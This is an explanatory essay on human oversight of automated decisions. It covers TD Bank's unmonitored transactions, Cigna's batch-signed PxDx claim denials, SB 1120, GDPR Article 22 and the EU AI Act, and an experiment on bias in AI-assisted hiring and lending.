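Banks have no fixed quota for rechecking the payments their monitoring software lets through, unlike American smear laboratories, which have a 10% rule. TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian banking group, kept 92% of its transactions out of the software, so no rule examined them. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, becoming the first bank to do so, according to the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives (2024).

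### From a payment to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them. Large banks do this with software that checks transactions against scenarios, which are rules with thresholds. One of TD's scenarios covered personal accounts that received at least two transfers totaling $10,000 or more within five business days. A match raises an alert, or flag, and an analyst examines that customer's activity. The analyst can close the alert, pass it on for further investigation or recommend a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency.

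TD's monitoring scenarios were fixed rules, not AI, but the case still bears on AI review because a machine-learning model can only score the transactions it is given. A bank has to decide which transactions to monitor whether it uses rules or models, and TD got that decision wrong.

Most of the detail comes from two documents. TD admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which is part of the bank's plea, but neither admitted nor denied the additional findings in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024).

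### What the software never saw

TD began limiting what it monitored as early as 2008. From about 2011 it excluded all domestic transfers over the ACH network (which carries wages, bill payments and many app payments), most cheques and transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, more than 14.6 billion transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. They made up 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These shares imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. Many of the unmonitored transactions must have been salaries and electricity bills, but the U.S. Department of Justice describes them as a mix of lower and higher risk.

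| Activity | How TD monitored it |
|---|---|
| Domestic ACH transfers | The software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of them |
| Cheques | TD left out most of them |
| Venmo, PayPal and similar apps (over $100 billion) | TD never created codes or specific scenarios for them |
| Zelle, a payment app (over $75 billion) | TD added it in 2020 to scenarios designed for wire transfers |
| Large cash deposits by businesses | TD switched several scenarios off in 2011 and left them off until late 2022 |

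TD did almost no effective monitoring of Zelle. The two wire scenarios were set to flag more than $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out over five days, while Zelle had limits of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. Sending $9,000 in five days would have used 90% of a customer's 30-day limit. Yet in 2021 TD told its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that it had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. According to FinCEN, TD expected the scenarios it cited to produce fewer than ten alerts a month.

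Nobody at TD systematically reviewed the exclusions after 2008. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, employees proposed monitoring domestic ACH transfers, without success. When a regulator discovered the gap, TD claimed that it had always rated these transfers as low risk, but it couldn't find any record of that analysis. It had in fact raised their rating to "medium" in 2012, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. TD's exclusions left whole types of payment without any review, unlike Meta's cross-check, which moved exempted posts to a different review.

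### Why better analysts couldn't have fixed it

Suppose 10,000 suspicious transactions pass through a bank, and 7,000 of them are of types that no scenario examines. The scenarios flag 80% of the other 3,000, and the analysts judge every alert correctly. The bank reports 2,400 of the 10,000, or 24%. A manager who audits the analysts' work will find no mistakes. Even if the scenarios flagged all 3,000, the bank would report only 30%.

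TD also mishandled alerts it did receive. In 2013 it paid $37.5 million because it had failed to report about $900 million in transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme, despite numerous alerts. In 2018 it had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts. Faster and more careful analysts would have caught some of what TD missed, but they would have had no alerts to review for most of the bank's transactions.

Da Ying Sze, whom employees knew as David, ran the largest laundering network in the case. He and his associates moved about $474 million through TD between 2018 and 2021, mostly by depositing cash at branches into other people's accounts and sending it on by wire or official bank cheque. On one day in July 2020, he made cash transactions of $372,000 at one New York branch and $290,000 at another. Branch employees knew about his activity, and one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need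 to shut this down LOL." Sze gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

Sze's cash had little to do with the large volume of unmonitored ACH transfers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars without triggering alerts because of the cash scenarios that TD had switched off in 2011. TD had meant to adjust those scenarios and turn them back on. FinCEN found that a paused scenario would have raised over 150 alerts on one group of customers who claimed to deal in precious metals. A small gap in monitoring can therefore do great damage if it covers activity that criminals use, and the 92% figure alone is a poor measure of how much crime TD missed.

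In all, three networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. Five employees helped one of them by opening accounts and supplying cash cards, and about $39 million went to Colombia through those accounts. FinCEN counted thousands of suspicious transactions, worth about $1.5 billion, that TD willfully failed to report. Both totals are minimums, because investigators could count only what they or the bank had found.

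### Testing below the line

Below-the-line testing checks whether a threshold is too high. The bank samples activity that falls just short of a scenario's threshold and has analysts investigate it as if it had raised an alert. If enough of these cases deserve a report, the bank lowers the threshold.

Suppose a bank has a monitoring scenario that flags customers who move $10,000 or more in five days. Over three months it raises 3,000 alerts, which lead to 240 reports. The bank also samples 100 customers from each of the two bands below the threshold.

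| Amount moved in five days | Customers | Cases examined | Cases worth reporting | Estimated total worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 3,000 | 3,000 | 240 | 240 |
| $9,000 to $9,999 | 1,500 | 100 | 5 | 75 |
| $8,000 to $8,999 | 2,500 | 100 | 1 | 25 |

If the bank's policy is to lower the threshold when at least 3% of a sample deserves a report, it will move the threshold to $9,000. Analysts then have 50% more alerts to read, and reports rise by about 31%. They read 20 alerts for each extra report, compared with 12.5 per report before the change.

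But the samples are small, so the true number of cases worth reporting could be anywhere from about 25 to 170 in the upper band, and as high as 135 in the lower one. The bank therefore can't rule out that it has opened the wrong band for review. It could examine a few hundred more cases before deciding. Even an imprecise test would help if launderers had worked out the threshold and were staying just below it, because the upper band would then contain an unusually high share of suspicious cases.

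TD knew about this method. After another American bank got into trouble in 2018 for stopping such tests, a senior executive in TD's US anti-money-laundering programme told an internal committee that TD tested below the threshold of every scenario. By then TD had effectively stopped the testing, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios.

But TD could have tested all 40 and learned nothing about domestic ACH transfers, because a payment type with no scenario has no threshold for its transactions to fall just below. The test also misses transactions whose scenarios are switched off. It would have worked poorly for Zelle too, because typical Zelle payments were so far below the wire thresholds.

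The first remedy, which requires no sampling, is to list every type of transaction and check which scenarios examine it. According to FinCEN, TD never did this, and for years its internal assessments recorded ACH transfers as covered although the software examined only international ones. When TD compared its old system with a replacement in 2023, the gap became obvious. One senior manager wrote, "WOW, there is a significant difference especially for monetary instruments and wires!" Executives then attended at least four presentations on the difference without telling regulators.

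A bank that knows which transactions it has excluded from monitoring still has to find out whether excluding them is safe. Reading individual transactions at random would tell it little. TD excluded an average of 2.3 billion a year, and by the rule of three, even if analysts found nothing suspicious in a random sample of 3,000, a year's exclusions could still include as many as 2.3 million suspicious transactions. Analysts would use their time much better if the bank ran a trial monitoring scenario on the excluded transactions and had them investigate a sample of the alerts.

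### Who decides what: the three lines

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three "lines". The model also gives people outside the review queue a reason to examine its coverage.

| Line | Its responsibility | What happened at TD |
|---|---|---|
| First: the business, including branches | Knows the customers and reports unusual activity | Branch staff reported people in Sze's network, but five employees elsewhere helped launderers |
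| Second: risk and compliance | Sets policies and scenarios, and oversees the first line | Leaders rejected or postponed new scenarios |
| Third: internal audit | Independently tests the work of the other two | Auditors found overdue scenario reviews in 2020, and TD still hadn't fixed the problems a year later |

The model doesn't by itself separate the people who choose what the software monitors from those who work on the alerts, because both can belong to the second line. Separating them makes sense because an analyst who could raise a threshold could shorten her own queue, and nobody would notice the extra misses.

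TD did separate them, but in a way that left no one responsible for the gap. The executive legally responsible for daily compliance in the US believed that technology problems were outside her supervision, and she had no direct authority over the head of anti-money-laundering technology, who ran the monitoring system. Both ultimately reported to the global head of anti-money laundering, who also set the department's budget. Every new scenario he approved would have created alerts for analysts whom he had to pay from a budget that wasn't supposed to grow.

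It would be better to give the final say on exclusions to someone whose budget doesn't pay for the resulting alerts. An expiry date on every exclusion would also help, so that a temporary pause couldn't last eleven years by default.

Separating analysts from decisions about coverage has a drawback, because analysts are often the first to notice what the scenarios miss. In May 2021, a TD analyst was investigating possible human trafficking that an employee had reported manually. The analyst found that many of the accounts used Zelle and similar services but that no automated alert had flagged the activity, and sent examples to a senior manager. Colleagues had requested a scenario for rapid Zelle payments in October 2020, and TD put one into use in February 2023. Analysts who can't change the coverage at least need someone who is required to respond when they report a gap.

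TD also had a form of population monitoring that could have exposed Sze. Throughout 2020, a regular report ranked customers and branches by their cash and bank-cheque activity. The February report showed that two companies in his network had bought $8.5 million in official bank cheques, $8.3 million of it with cash. The compliance executive who received these reports didn't read them carefully because she assumed colleagues were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. According to FinCEN, she commented only to ask for the report every quarter instead of every month.

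### Testing, certification and models

New York's Department of Financial Services has a regulation, Part 504, aimed at failures in monitoring systems. It requires the institutions it covers to test their monitoring from end to end, before and after they put it into use. The tests include checks of how data reaches the system, how the institution codes its transactions, whether the scenarios' logic works, and what the system outputs. The institution must also keep reviewing whether its scenarios and thresholds still suit its risks. Every year, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance.

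Checking the transaction codes would have exposed the gap in TD's ACH monitoring, since the codes for 98% of the transfers didn't exist. But Part 504 covers banks chartered by New York and state-licensed branches of foreign banks, while TD Bank has a national charter and is regulated by the OCC. Certification also depends on what the signatory knows, so an executive who relied on TD's internal assessments could have certified in good faith that the bank monitored ACH transfers.

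The 2011 version of the Federal Reserve and OCC's guidance on model risk applied during the years covered by TD's plea. It called for banks to examine a model's design, monitor its performance, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and have people who didn't build the model challenge it. A validator who examines only the transactions that enter a model could approve it without noticing that most transactions never enter it.

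TD's own validators came fairly close to identifying the problem. In 2015 they judged the bank's method of adjusting thresholds statistically inadequate. In 2017 they found that its categories of laundering were too broad to show whether the scenarios covered its risks, and advised the bank to focus on catching real cases as well as avoiding false alerts. TD accepted the advice, but in 2020 half of the mandatory scenario reviews were still outstanding after three years.

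### "Regrettable spend"

Banks have a serious argument that wider coverage would overwhelm analysts with alerts, most of which turn out to be harmless. According to TD's internal figures, adding every high-risk country to its cash-machine scenarios would have increased the monthly alerts from those scenarios by more than 250%. The bank also estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from its new monitoring system. An outside consultant had warned in 2019 that the large number of alerts from outdated scenarios kept staff from concentrating on high-risk customers. Turan's simulation of tired reviewers also supports this argument.

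American law requires a bank's monitoring to be "risk-based", so a bank need not scrutinise every payment equally. *$3B TD Bank AML Settlement Is A Wake-Up Call For All Banks* (2024), by the law firm Bradley, accepts that domestic transfers can be fairly low-risk at some institutions. A bank that examined salary payments as closely as million-dollar cash deposits would waste its analysts' time.

According to the authorities in the TD case, a bank must judge its risks first and then pay for enough staff. TD instead started from the budget, which it expected every department to keep level from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". Spending on the US anti-money-laundering programme was lower in 2021 than in 2018, even though the bank's profits rose by about 26% over that period. Managers put off scenario projects to save money, and in late 2021 they described developing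 new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely necessary.

FinCEN also objected to how TD measured success. Early on, the bank adjusted its scenarios mainly according to the share of alerts that led to suspicious activity reports (the queue's precision) and gave little attention to the suspicious activity that the scenarios missed. Later, its leaders approved changes to the list of monitored countries only if these "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove a country that had become safer but couldn't add one that had become more dangerous.

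False alerts and misses can also share a cause, and fixing it can reduce both. TD applied the same dollar thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a one-person business. A threshold low enough to catch unusual activity at the small business will raise constant alerts on the large company, while a threshold high enough to avoid those alerts will miss the small business's unusual activity. Setting separate thresholds for each kind of customer would improve the scenarios without necessarily adding alerts.

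The tradeoff still applies to the payments that TD excluded. Neither the plea nor FinCEN's findings include an estimate of how much additional laundering full ACH monitoring would have caught, or how many harmless customers it would have flagged, so it's impossible to say how much ACH monitoring would have been worthwhile. TD didn't have those figures either, but it could have gathered some of them by running a trial scenario at any time after 2012.

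### The penalties and the repairs

TD agreed to pay about $3.09 billion in all, including over $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. It also accepted five years of probation and three years of oversight by an independent monitor, according to Legal Newsline. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) reported a $434 billion cap on the total assets of TD's US banks.

The plea agreement requires regular threshold tests and reports to management on patterns and outliers, as White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ’s First Money Laundering Plea* describes. Similar reports showed Sze's activity in 2020, so someone will also have to check that managers read the new ones.

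Part of the repair work appears to be about a year late. In December 2024 the bank planned to finish its remaining management actions in 2026 and check them in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Says Earnings Growth ‘Challenging’ Amid AML Remediation*. Two years later, its chief executive was confident of delivering the actions in 2027, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported. TD spent $507 million on the programme in its 2025 financial year, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, and $561 million in 2026. It expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027.

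TD phased in its new monitoring system from August 2024. TD says in *Managing Risk at TD* that the system covers a broader range of scenarios, and MoneySense reports in *TD Bank opening 100 new branches in the U.S* that this coverage is assessed more often. These changes address the original failure most directly. The best evidence that they have worked would be the share of each type of transaction that the system now examines. Bradley lists the percentage monitored among the questions that regulators expect every bank to ask itself.

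TD added machine-learning models to its monitoring in 2025 and planned more, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Scales AI to Fix AML Program*. These models may find combinations of behaviour that fixed rules miss, or rank alerts for analysts. But the bank raised almost no alerts on domestic ACH transfers for more than a decade, so if TD trains the models on its past alerts and reports, they will have very few examples of suspicious ones.

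The bank is also re-examining old transactions in what it calls lookback reviews. MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call* lists these reviews among the major work still to finish. If they include payments that no scenario covered, they could supply some of the missing examples.

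## What the law requires: a human decision on the case or supervision of the system

Most of TD Bank's transactions never reached an analyst. At Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers, a doctor signed every refusal from a system called PxDx, but this probably didn't amount to a review. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

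### How PxDx worked

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list rather than an AI model. It matches tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for them. When a claim didn't match, the software marked it for refusal and passed it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one recalled signing 50 in ten seconds. Cigna had doctors sign the refusals because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

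At 1.2 seconds each, reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for another kind of decision, whether to approve expensive care in advance, according to a later report by the same two organisations (republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group). At that rate, the PxDx refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 77 doctors each reviewing for 130 hours a month for two months. Some medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

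Former Cigna executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many of the cheaper claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. The usual review could cost more than that, so the refusals were worth making only if reviewers spent little time on them.

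Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors refused claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so a refusal affected only who paid.

Cigna could well use the same list to approve matching claims and refuse the others, so its description of the list's purpose may be partly true. Its denial about the doctors is harder to believe, because Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx refusals. He defended the practice, arguing that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that checking each by hand would add expense without improving medicine.

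None of this shows how many refusals were wrong. The 1.2 seconds suggest that the doctors contributed almost nothing, but the list may have been mostly right. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals couldn't establish the error rate either. ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that was for refusals of advance approval. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so even a reversal rate for PxDx refusals would be weak evidence about the patients who paid without appealing.

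### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They claim it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue and dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend those claims (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025).

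He also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Standing is a practical problem for anyone who wants to challenge such a system. A refusal letter signed by a doctor looks the same whether the doctor read the file or rejected a batch of claims with a click, and the insurer holds the records that would show which happened.

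The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) lists six plaintiffs. By August 2026 there were two, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the timetable both sides proposed, the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October 2026 to represent a class of patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut also concerns PxDx and shares witnesses with this one. It will therefore be some time before a trial tests whether signing refusals in batches counts as reviewing them.

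### California's answer: a doctor must consider the case

California tightened its rules in 2024 with SB 1120, which took effect the following January (Fenwick, *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review and Management*). The law, as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 1120*, 2024), bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

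The law's wording covers a simple list like PxDx, and it applies to reviews after treatment as well as before it. A doctor who signs 50 refusals without opening a file hasn't considered any patient's history. The insurer must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal, which might discourage a doctor from signing 60,000 a month.

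Software is still allowed to approve claims by itself, so in Baum and Laux's terms the doctor is a gate only for refusals. This protects patients from wrongful refusals but allows some wrongful payments. It may also change which claims an insurer contests. If Cigna had to pay for a real review of every nerve test, it would probably go back to paying for most of the tests, which would be good for those patients and slightly worse for whoever pays the premiums.

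The law gives an insurer five business days to decide an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for a review after treatment. It doesn't set a minimum time for a doctor to spend on a case or a maximum number of cases she may decide in a day. An insurer that falls behind can therefore meet the deadlines by hiring doctors or by giving each case less time.

SB 1120 also requires some population monitoring. Insurers must "periodically" review the tool's performance and outcomes, and their quality programmes must examine complaints and trends. But the law doesn't set how often they must do this or how many refusals they must reread. The regulator can inspect the tool and impose penalties. It would help to ask for handling times too, which Cigna already recorded in monthly scorecards for its doctors. An average of 1.2 seconds would strongly suggest that doctors weren't properly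 reviewing claims, but an average of 40 seconds would be much harder to judge, since some claims are simple.

Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued in a statement on the California State Senate site that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's medical history and needs. Neither does a doctor in a hurry. The law can require her to look at the history, but without some rule on time or volume, its effect depends heavily on how closely regulators check. (It also leaves many patients out, because state insurance law generally doesn't reach health plans that employers fund themselves.)

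### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then the person keeps some protection, and where the exception rests on a contract or consent, they can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

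An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder with a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA supplied a score and a lender refused the loan, so SCHUFA had arguably decided nothing. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a doctor's click wouldn't turn PxDx's output into a human decision, although a court might doubt that a $350 bill affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

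The EU's AI Act focuses more on the system. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Three of its articles divide the work between the company that develops a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It doesn't require a person to examine every decision, but overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of including that psychological term in the statute.

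Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor how the system runs and tell the provider if it presents a risk. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after selling it. This is population monitoring across all customers, and it could reveal a fault that each customer sees only a few times.

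| Rule | Who must act | Job it mainly creates | Numbers it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1120 | Health insurer | Case review of every refusal | Longest time for a decision |
| GDPR Article 22 | Whoever makes the automated decision | Case review, often at the person's request | None |
| AI Act Article 14 | Provider | Makes both jobs possible | Two people must confirm a match by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions |
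| AI Act Article 26 | Deployer | Both, with continuous monitoring | Logs kept for at least six months |
| AI Act Article 72 | Provider | Population monitoring | None |

All four European articles would apply if a bank used AI to refuse loans. The supplier would have to build in an override and track errors across banks, and the bank would have to appoint trained staff and monitor refusal rates. An applicant could insist that a person reconsider her case, but this right is the weakest of these safeguards if she doesn't know that software refused her or doesn't think it worth complaining.

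Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, but the AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

PxDx might fall entirely outside the AI Act. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but doesn't expressly include refusing private claims. The GDPR and SB 1120 apply to simpler software too, which seems better for protecting patients because a wrong refusal harms them just as much whatever kind of software produced it.

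None of these texts sets a sampling rate or a maximum caseload, whereas American smear laboratories must recheck 10% of negative cases and keep to a daily limit on slides. One reason is that the smear rule covers a single task, so regulators could work out what was feasible. The AI Act covers both exam marking and border control, and no single percentage would suit both. But a law could require each deployer to choose a sampling rate and a maximum caseload, then publish and justify them. New York's Part 504 moves toward this with its yearly certification.

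### The conditions for real oversight

The EDPS's September 2025 paper gives a more practical account of what overseers need, though it expressly avoids interpreting the law. It adopts four conditions from earlier research: the overseer must have a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the decisions to be fair.

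PxDx clearly failed on information, because the doctors didn't see the patients' records. It probably failed on intentions too, because the doctors' employer sent them a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared cases, which suggested that it valued speed. ProPublica's account doesn't suggest that the doctors lacked the technical means to reject a refusal, but without the records they would have had little reason to.

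When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS says the organisation should presume that the process is automated and apply safeguards accordingly, which is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA. EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, this figure doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. Auditors could learn more by having officers record their own assessment before seeing the system's.

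The paper also recommends something like the planted items in Anthropic's experiment. Threat Image Projection, a technology used in airport screening, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. This feedback makes it a training method as well as a test.

EDPS accepts sampling where there are too many decisions to review individually, but warns that it usually finds an error after the decision has taken effect and does nothing for people whose cases fall outside the sample. To reduce these problems, it wants samples that represent different groups, higher sampling rates where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and a way to report findings to the system's designers. It gives no minimum rate, so an insurer like Cigna that wanted to comply could reread one refusal in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

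### Professionals with a biased adviser

Good conditions may not be enough if the overseers share the system's faults or don't correct them. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The study took place online, although the EDPS calls it a field experiment.

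The researchers first had 528 people play the role of applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version left out both inputs.

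Each professional then made twelve choices between two applicants, either for a job or for a loan. The researchers gave 460 of them no AI advice, 474 the fair version and 477 the generic one. They told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they had chosen performed well.

They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and they did not follow either very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice.

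Even so, the advice changed the results. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one didn't remove nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

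Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but a biased system can still affect thousands of choices even if people mostly ignore its advice. If the advice raised the share of men chosen from 50% to 55%, 500 more men would be chosen in 10,000 choices between a man and a woman. As with the benefits agency's refusals by county, someone would have to compare whole groups to see the bias.

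The experiment has limits as a test of the AI Act. Payments averaged about four to six euros, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. Participants also made the choice themselves with advice, rather than checking a decision a system had already made. But the researchers told them that the generic system used gender and nationality. Real overseers would rarely get so clear a warning, so they may find bias harder to correct.

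In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that the EU should move from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system that also monitors outcomes.

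### Should the law demand a reviewer or evidence?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms create a false sense of security (Green, 2022). People can't reliably do the checking these policies require, yet their presence makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Working conditions are often part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers with tight schedules and many cases to review.

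He would put the burden on institutions, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

PxDx is a private system, but it closely fits the first half of Green's argument. State rules called for a doctor's review, Cigna supplied doctors' signatures, and its lawyers approved the arrangement, according to a former official who helped conceive it. The requirement for a human made the refusals look like medical judgments, which the list alone wouldn't have done.

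Cigna could also have collected evidence with about 67 hours of work, by drawing 1,000 of the 300,000 refusals at random and having doctors spend four minutes reading each full file. If the doctors had reversed 200, Cigna would have known that about 60,000 patients, give or take 7,500, had probably received a wrong refusal in two months, and that its doctors' signatures had prevented none of those errors. It would then have struggled to present the signatures to a regulator as a working safeguard.

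Defenders of individual review object that supervising only the system treats a refusal as a data point. They argue that someone an insurer has wrongly refused is owed a hearing, in which a person considers her circumstances, listens to her answer and gives reasons. An error rate of 1% among 300,000 people still leaves 3,000 with a wrong decision and no hearing. The argument doesn't depend on hearings making the system more accurate, since even someone with a weak claim may be entitled to have a person consider it.

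The case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, supports requiring a human decision on each case, because statistics about Cigna's PxDx system would not have got his bill paid. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found that the test had been medically necessary.

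But he was a physician who suspected that nobody had read his file, and he kept going after losing once. If 5% of the 300,000 appealed, 285,000 didn't. In the example with 60,000 wrong refusals, even if those patients appealed at twice the expected rate and always won, 54,000 of them would still have to pay. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the insurer's financial logic as denying claims and seeing which ones come back on appeal. A right to a hearing on request can't do much against that. SB 1120 requires individual consideration before the refusal, which is a much stronger protection if it actually happens.

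Population monitoring can do more for those 54,000 people than its critics allow. PxDx is a list, so its errors probably share causes, as the benefits agency's mistakes on weekly pay did. If the sample showed that Cigna wrongly refused vitamin D tests for patients with bone pain, the company could search for all such patients and pay them without waiting for an appeal. A successful appeal could start the same search. ProPublica reports that Cigna eventually paid van Terheyden's bill, but mentions no check of other patients with the same refusal.

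Monitoring the list wouldn't help a patient whose unusual history makes a usually useless test necessary. The list would be right for nearly everyone with her diagnosis, so monitors would have no reason to change it. Only someone who read her file could see that it was wrong for her. That person may also need to be independent of the insurer, since van Terheyden's first appeal went to a doctor on Cigna's staff and failed.
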